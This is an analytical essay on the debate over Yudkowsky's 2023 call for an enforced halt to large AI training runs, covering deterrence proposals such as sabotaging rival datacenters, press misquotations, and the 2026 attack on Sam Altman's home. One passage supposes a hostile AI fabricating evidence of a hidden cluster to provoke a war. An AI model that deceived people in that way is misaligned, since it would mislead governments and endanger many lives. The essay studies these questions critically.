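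Above all, Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Nor did the other targets that Scher and colleagues cite: Iraq again in 1998, and Iran, which was hit by the Stuxnet cyberattack and then by Israeli and American airstrikes in June 2025. China is a closer parallel to bombing a great power. The United States seriously considered a strike to cripple China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, but held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

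### The charge of brinkmanship

The day after the article appeared, the pseudonymous EA Forum writer titotal (2023) attacked the policy in *Nuclear brinksmanship is not a good AI x-risk strategy*. titotal had already inferred that Yudkowsky probably meant threatening to bomb datacenters in nuclear-armed countries, so the clarification a day later did not answer the objections. titotal accepts that the policy may make sense for someone who is almost certain of extinction, but argues against it for everyone else.

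titotal imagines China's leader, Xi Jinping, giving the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, and threatening to bomb datacenters in Silicon Valley if it refuses. titotal puts the chance that Washington would comply below 1 percent. American officials would suspect a bluff and expect more demands if they gave in. They would probably hide their datacenters and speed up AI research in the hope of developing a defence. When the six months ran out, China would either back down and look foolish or start a war.

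In replies under the post, RobertM said that the purpose of the treaty is to stop training runs, not to extract concessions, so the fear of endless further demands is misplaced. Daniel_Eth expected the allies to ask nicely first, then try diplomacy, sanctions and military threats, in that order. titotal answered by comparing two treaties that differ only in whether members may bomb nuclear-armed countries. He argued that their results differ only if such a country starts building, and that the clause then leads back to the ultimatum.

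That leaves out the main purpose of a threat, which is to affect whether the country starts building at all. The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished between deterring someone from doing a thing and compelling them to undo it, and thought compelling was usually harder. Xi's imaginary ultimatum would have to compel, because OpenAI already exists, while a threat against a country with no large clusters would only have to deter. But in 2023 the United States and China both had many large clusters, and a threat of airstrikes could not have made either give them up without risking the war it was meant to avoid. They would have to join willingly, and the threat could then help to keep smaller powers from breaking the ban. titotal himself thought such a clause might work after a disaster, if an AI trained on a GPT-4-sized cluster had killed millions of people and both sides saw clusters as a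 kind of super-weapon.

He also doubted that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war would need to risk it, since it could instead spend trillions on alignment research and cut a defiant country off from chips and the internet. A commenter called Larks replied that the world takes murder seriously too, and still has police. David Mathers pointed out that this argument would justify force against any threat. Another commenter observed that most treaties rest on sanctions, or on the fear that the other side will stop complying as well, rather than on armed force. Nobody in the discussion disputed that non-violent pressure is the better place to start. They disagreed about what to do when it fails, and Yudkowsky thinks a single failure could kill everyone.

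titotal's objection about fairness is harder to answer. He imagines that Uganda builds a cluster to look for a cure for a local disease, and that countries with which it has no treaty order it to stop and then bomb it. RobertM thought the case improbable, and said that nobody may play Russian roulette with other people's lives for an unrelated benefit. In the March 2023 note, Yudkowsky conceded part of the point, writing that most international agreements bind only the countries that sign them and that an alliance that declares it will strike a non-signatory is "extraordinary". He defended such an alliance by arguing that a plan that needed every country's consent would be impossible.

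Signing would not give Uganda much say either. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council can amend the treaty without the other members' votes. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it could still be attacked afterwards. In return, members could buy chips and run AI services, which would be valuable to a poor country. But two great powers would decide what everyone else may build, which is worth accepting if the risk of extinction is high but hard to defend if it is low.

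titotal's last objection is that a hostile AI could use the policy to start a war. It would not need a single chip, only convincing false evidence that Russia had a hidden cluster, much like the false reports about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. RobertM replied that people facing an AI that capable would already be dead, and that a nuclear war would cost the AI a lot too. Daniel_Eth found it unlikely that such an AI would depend on this one trick. They are probably right about a superintelligence, but human beings can fake or misread evidence as well. Daniel_Eth granted that governments have used false claims about weapons to justify wars. Yudkowsky would have the allies act on what "intelligence says", and Scher and colleagues do not define credible evidence or require anyone's approval before an attack.

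The danger is greatest if the suspected site is in the United States or China, where an airstrike would be an act of war between nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues mention gentler ways to stop either country from breaking out of the agreement, but leave them out of their draft. Each country could install switches in the other's clusters that can permanently disable the chips, or manufacturers could make chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing a licence. The two governments could also keep important hardware in third countries, which could seize it. None of these measures would work on chips a government had hidden from the start.

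### Sabotage without a treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues also discuss attacks on datacenters, but their argument starts from rivalry between states. A state that built a superintelligence could dominate the others if it kept control of it, and would endanger everyone if it did not. Rivals have a reason to wreck the project in either case, and each state knows that its own project is vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the same two reasons why China might act against an American project, and adds that American developers probably could not hide their progress from Chinese spies.

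The attacks would begin covertly. Insiders might tamper with the training data, or hackers might degrade a training run so that the model performed poorly and its makers could easily blame bad luck. If that failed, a state could openly launch cyberattacks on the data center's cooling or power supply, and then fire missiles at the building. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles are probably unnecessary. They also doubt that anyone could avoid attack by building underground, because construction would take three to five times as long and the total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars.

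They agree with Yudkowsky that people may get only one chance to keep control of an AI that improves itself, that treaties fail without the threat of force, and that states should make clear in advance what they would attack. Like him, they want governments to track chips. They differ from him mostly on who acts and when.

| | The 2023 demand | Mutual sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | Allies enforcing a worldwide ban | Any rival state, for its own safety |
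| What provokes it | A GPU cluster built outside the agreement | A project that could bring dominance or loss of control |
| Means | Airstrike | Mostly spying and cyberattacks, with missiles near the end |
| Other AI development | No large training runs by anyone | Continues, including for the military |
| Duration | No end date | A standoff not meant to last for decades |

Mutual sabotage requires much less of political leaders than Yudkowsky's halt does. They don't have to believe that AI could cause extinction or trust a treaty. They only have to fear that a rival will get ahead, and most of them already do. It also allows armies to adopt AI, which removes the hardest part of Yudkowsky's demand.

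Deterrence depends on states recognising a dangerous project in time. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, expect states to threaten projects they see as imminent threats to their survival. If, as Yudkowsky argues, nobody knows where the dangerous threshold lies, a state that waits until the threat looks imminent may act too late. States could also disagree about which projects count. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections to separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, perhaps carried out by AI systems so that no human sees the secrets. Inspectors would have to judge what a datacenter is training and how capable the result might become, whereas under Yudkowsky's ban they would mainly have to check for unauthorised large clusters.

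## How the demands were reported, misquoted and defended

Yudkowsky's forecast came up at the White House press briefing on 30 March 2023, the day after TIME published it. Peter Doocy of Fox News told the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, that a thousand of the world's smartest people wanted the government to regulate AI, and asked whether it would. She pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles for developers that the administration had released the previous October, and to a "comprehensive process" under way. Doocy then cited an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who thought that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she would agree that this did not sound good.

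People in the room laughed, and so did Jean-Pierre. "It sounds crazy," Doocy went on. "But is it?" In the White House transcript, Jean-Pierre returns to the comprehensive process, a phrase she used five times in the exchange, and ends by thanking him "for the drama". Doocy had set the question up as a joke, but she answered it much as she had just answered his serious question. Wikipedia's statement that the question went to President Joe Biden is wrong. Doocy asked Jean-Pierre whether Biden worried that AI could become self-aware, and she did not say.

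The exchange became a meme. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviewed the TIME article and the reactions to it, likened Jean-Pierre's answer to *Don't Look Up*, a film in which politicians and television hosts make light of a comet heading for Earth. Doocy had mentioned only the forecast and the pause, and nobody asked Jean-Pierre about GPU clusters, airstrikes or the risk of nuclear war. Doocy had also left out Yudkowsky's "most likely", which made the forecast sound certain.

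### What the press made of the article

Vice focused on those parts and ran the headline "AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI". Yudkowsky had said that human extinction would be worse than nuclear war. Since he expects advanced AI to cause extinction, the headline more or less follows from his beliefs. But readers who don't share them will think he prefers nuclear war to more capable chatbots.

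Vice's story has plainer mistakes than its headline. The reporter wrote that Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that kept researching AI, but he had proposed only conventional airstrikes. The reporter also described his proposed ceiling on computing power as a limit on "power draw", meaning electricity. Yudkowsky wanted to limit the total amount of calculation. A limit on electricity restricts how fast a datacenter can calculate, and a developer could get round it by training for longer or buying chips that do more work per watt. Later, the reporter misquoted Yudkowsky as saying "anything but a conflict of national interests", though the correct wording appears a few paragraphs earlier.

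Vice printed the enforcement sentences almost in full, so a careful reader could have caught the nuclear mistake. Its main objection, that an airstrike on a datacenter in the United States or China would start a war, does not depend on any of these errors. But the reporter imagined the two countries bombing each other, whereas Yudkowsky wanted both to join the agreement.

Futurism was more accurate, quoting the ceiling correctly and keeping the condition that a country outside the agreement must be building a cluster before anyone attacks. But it also said Yudkowsky wanted to shut AI down "by any means necessary", a phrase he had not written. He had listed particular means, all for governments to use.

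Three shorter summaries are close to the text. AI Magazine's *Rogue data centres may need to be destroyed* opens with the idea that "we may have to bomb rogue data centres", keeping both the "rogue" and the "may". The newsletter Every described the "lawful destruction" of rogue datacenters. Yudkowsky would probably accept "lawful", though it is less clear whether anyone could lawfully bomb a country that had signed nothing. In its profile of him later that year, TIME (2023) listed a total halt, multinational agreements and airstrikes "in the case of violations". This is the best of the three, but "violations" is slightly inaccurate, because the airstrike in Yudkowsky's article was meant for a country that had not joined the agreement and so could not violate it.

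### "Bombing" and "nuking" datacenters

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky complains that opponents quote him as calling for "bombing datacenters" or "nuking datacenters", when he actually wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He had thought that, even out of context, this could only mean states protecting a ban that already worked, and not "some guy with a truck bomb" attacking one datacenter while all the others kept running. He says that people he corrects protest that he pretty much said it, and he replies that if the difference is worth lying about, it must be important.

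Critics are right that an airstrike is a bombing, and even Yudkowsky's defenders use the word. Mowshowitz wrote that the point of being willing to bomb a datacenter is to stop anyone from building it. "He would bomb datacenters" is a reasonable paraphrase if it includes the condition, but it is false as a quotation because Yudkowsky didn't write those words. Without the condition, people who haven't read the article will imagine an attack on existing datacenters, which Yudkowsky wanted governments to close by law and agreement.

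Yudkowsky also goes too far when he calls these misquotations lies. He accuses only some accelerationists (people who want AI developed faster), but someone who remembers the gist of an article and gets the words wrong is not lying. People who still present the wrong words as a quotation after he has objected have less of an excuse.

"Nuking datacenters" is also a wrong paraphrase, because Yudkowsky wrote about an airstrike, not a nuclear strike. Mowshowitz could see how people combined the airstrike with the accepted risk of nuclear war and arrived at a nuclear first strike, but insisted that Yudkowsky had never called for any use of nuclear weapons.

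### The charge of calling for violence

Many of the loudest critics in 2023 accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence. Mowshowitz answered that people normally use that phrase for urging others to break the law, start a war or carry out a specific attack. If it also covered rules that police or soldiers would enforce, anyone who supports taxes would be calling for violence.

Yudkowsky had made a similar distinction. In February 2023 he wrote that people on his side never advocate violence, and then had to explain that by violence he meant individuals initiating force. He did not oppose the police, and he even favoured, in principle, military force to shut down laboratories working on superpathogens.

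This defence works better for the closure of American datacenters than for the airstrike. Bombing a country that has joined no agreement would be an act of war, which falls under Mowshowitz's own definition. But Yudkowsky asked for a commitment to attack under stated conditions, not for an attack. Supporters of military alliances ask for something similar, and people don't usually call that incitement.

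Other critics argued that if Yudkowsky and his allies really believed their forecasts, they would be killing people. Mowshowitz noticed that the writer Mike Solana had made this argument while also warning that the group's words would get somebody killed. Both claims could be true if the followers were more sincere than the leaders. But if critics make both, a person who sincerely expects extinction has no way to say so that those critics would accept.

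### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate and hurt nobody. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. The FBI agent Alexis Villalobos alleges in *Criminal Complaint* (2026) that Moreno-Gama hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair less than an hour and a half later and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police found incendiary devices, kerosene and a document on him. Villalobos says Moreno-Gama listed names and addresses of AI executives and investors in the document, wrote about "our impending extinction", and said that if he was going to advocate killing he "must lead by example".

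The state charges include two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard (Fortune, 2026). Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His lawyer told reporters in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time, and a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

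Villalobos does not mention Yudkowsky, but Moreno-Gama had done so in a January interview with journalists from Longview Investigations, who had found his posts on the forum of Stop AI, a protest group. He told them that the arguments of "people like Yudkowsky, Max Tegmark, Connor Leahy" had drawn him in, and that he rarely heard good answers to them. This connects him to Yudkowsky's ideas, but there is no sign that he took the idea of violence from the TIME article. He had told one of the journalists that he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", after Luigi Mangione, the man charged with murdering a health insurance executive.

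The groups he had approached quickly distanced themselves from him. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, told reporters that he had posted 34 messages on its public forum in two years and had no role in the organisation (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*). The partisan site Garry's List said he had six "community roles". Both accounts may be true, because a role on Discord, which hosts the forum, is often just a label on a user's account. Stop AI said he had asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would.

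### Who was to blame?

Two days after the attack, Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, wrote that "the doomers" should look hard at what they had "helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). He also called the attack the logical outcome of "If we build it everyone dies", which misquotes the title of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter against AI alarmism, also named Yudkowsky. She told Goldman in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious followers "even without explicit calls for violence".

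This charge differs from the one in 2023. Krishnan and Weiss-Blatt were blaming the forecast of extinction, so rewording the airstrike sentence would not have satisfied them. Their charge also covers many more people. Altman himself has said that AI could have extreme outcomes, and some of those who replied to Krishnan pointed out that AI executives in general have said the same.

Weiss-Blatt had evidence from more than one incident. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, was threatening to murder people at its offices. He had allegedly already assaulted another leader of the group in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Two such cases in five months from a small movement make it hard to attribute the Altman attack solely to one man's illness. But hostility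 to AI can also turn violent without a forecast of extinction. Days before the attack on Altman, somebody fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a datacenter, and the councillor found a note reading "No data centers".

In *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, the journalist Robert Wright (2026) argues that nobody is morally responsible for a crime they neither encouraged nor intended, but that people may still ask whether some kinds of speech make crimes more likely. If they do, he would also count the industry's behaviour. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $50 million to a political fund that works against AI regulation, and Wright sees no reason to think that Yudkowsky's arguments influenced the attacker more than the impression that rich people were keeping those arguments out of politics. Wright admits that he was speculating, as was everyone else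 who explained the attack within days.

### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* the same month. He begins with a remark by the humorist P. J. O'Rourke that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head. He says it would be beneath his dignity to pretend that a treaty against superintelligence would not also rest on force. But he argues that people can avoid the force of the law by obeying it, while nobody can learn the rules of every angry stranger. He wants Altman to fear only the law, not "fire in the night".

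One commenter accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that it always comes from states. The commenter argued that Parliament fought Charles I in the English Civil War because he was breaking the established rules. Governments can indeed be capricious and private groups principled, which weakens any general rule that only states may use force. But this does little to justify somebody with a Molotov cocktail in San Francisco, who has courts, elections and a free press available.

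Yudkowsky's second argument is that private violence would not work, even for someone with no moral objection to it. Other companies and researchers would carry on, and the public would turn against the cause. He compares it to a parent killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which would not help however certain the parent was of the diagnosis. A commenter replied that the attacker would not recognise himself in this comparison, because Altman has some influence on AI, while the puppies have none on the cancer. He suggested that a better comparison would be a man who hates cancer and bombs nuclear power stations.

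Moreno-Gama seems to have known the argument already. When the Longview interviewer asked in January whether someone should kill Altman, he answered that one person would not make "that much of a dent". Three months later, if the allegations are true, he tried to kill Altman anyway. The line about leading by example suggests that he may have hoped others would follow. Yudkowsky can reply that even a wave of attacks in one country would leave datacenters running in others, but that argument is longer, and an agitated 20-year-old may not follow all of it.

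Yudkowsky cites statistics that nonviolent movements succeed more often than violent ones, at least in states with functioning police. One commenter who had reviewed the research on protests was 80 percent confident that violent ones don't work but only 40 percent confident that they backfire. Another objected that such research is biased, because few scholars want to publish a finding that violence works and because successful groups tend to hide what they did. So there is fair support for the claim that the attack gained nothing, but less for the claim that it did harm.

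Yudkowsky also accuses some accelerationists of taunting his side to prove its sincerity by attacking somebody. He tells young readers that the people taunting them obviously expect to benefit. He thinks leaders should ask their followers to behave, but that society can't reasonably demand much more of them, given how common mental illness is. Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risks, asks for more. He doesn't blame the AI safety community either, but in the story that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried, he said that preventing radicalisation "needs to be an active, ongoing effort". Covarrubias has the stronger argument. A movement that tells people everyone they love is about to die can expect some of them to react badly, and it would lose little by preparing for that.

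### Did it help to be so plain?

Yudkowsky explains in the same essay why he mentioned airstrikes. Some treaties exist only on paper, and he wanted readers to know that this one had to be real. He also expected that if he left enforcement out, critics would dismiss him for not realising that somebody might have to enforce "his pretty treaty". And he thinks that wars often start because one side fails to see what the other will do. This third reason is a good one for governments about to warn a country against building a cluster, but a weaker one for publishing the warning in an American magazine before any government had agreed to the policy.

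Mowshowitz's criticism is the most useful here because he agreed with so much of Yudkowsky's case. He thought the proposal was the only sane one available to someone with Yudkowsky's beliefs, and he wanted global limits on training runs himself, although he was less sure of disaster. Even so, he would have left out the two most quoted sentences and asked for the same treaty in softer terms. Afterwards, Yudkowsky felt bound to answer every hypothetical question people sent him, joking that he would otherwise lose his "magic powers". Mowshowitz disliked this too, and thought at least two of the answers were both wrong and unwise.

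Others admired the candour. The pseudonymous commentator Roon looked down on people who predict doom but won't say outright what follows from it. But the economist Tyler Cowen took Yudkowsky's bluntness as a sign that he was not so intelligent. Mowshowitz wondered what, by that reasoning, Cowen would expect a highly intelligent AI to hide.

Some listeners thought Yudkowsky's willingness to use airstrikes was reason enough to stop the discussion. Vivek Haldar, in *AI doomers will doom us*, grants that Yudkowsky's arguments are "pretty sophisticated", but thinks podcast hosts should have stopped him as soon as he accepted a risk of nuclear war because, in Haldar's view, he was willing to doom humanity for real to prevent a theoretical doom. The airstrike passage also troubled some people who were already worried about AI. In one early online discussion, a commenter treated it as the kind of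 crazy-sounding scheme that comes from trusting a quick calculation of expected value, but edited the remark after somebody pointed out that Yudkowsky was not calling for any particular strike now.

Mowshowitz hesitated to call the article a mistake, since it had come up at the White House and nobody could tell which of its bold statements was responsible. The transcript is some evidence that it wasn't the airstrike sentence, because Doocy quoted the forecast without mentioning airstrikes, and his first question was about an open letter that didn't mention them either. The softer version Mowshowitz had in mind would have kept everything Doocy used. The airstrike sentence got the article into Vice, Futurism and AI Magazine, but it was also the source of most of the misquotations, and Yudkowsky was still explaining it three years later.
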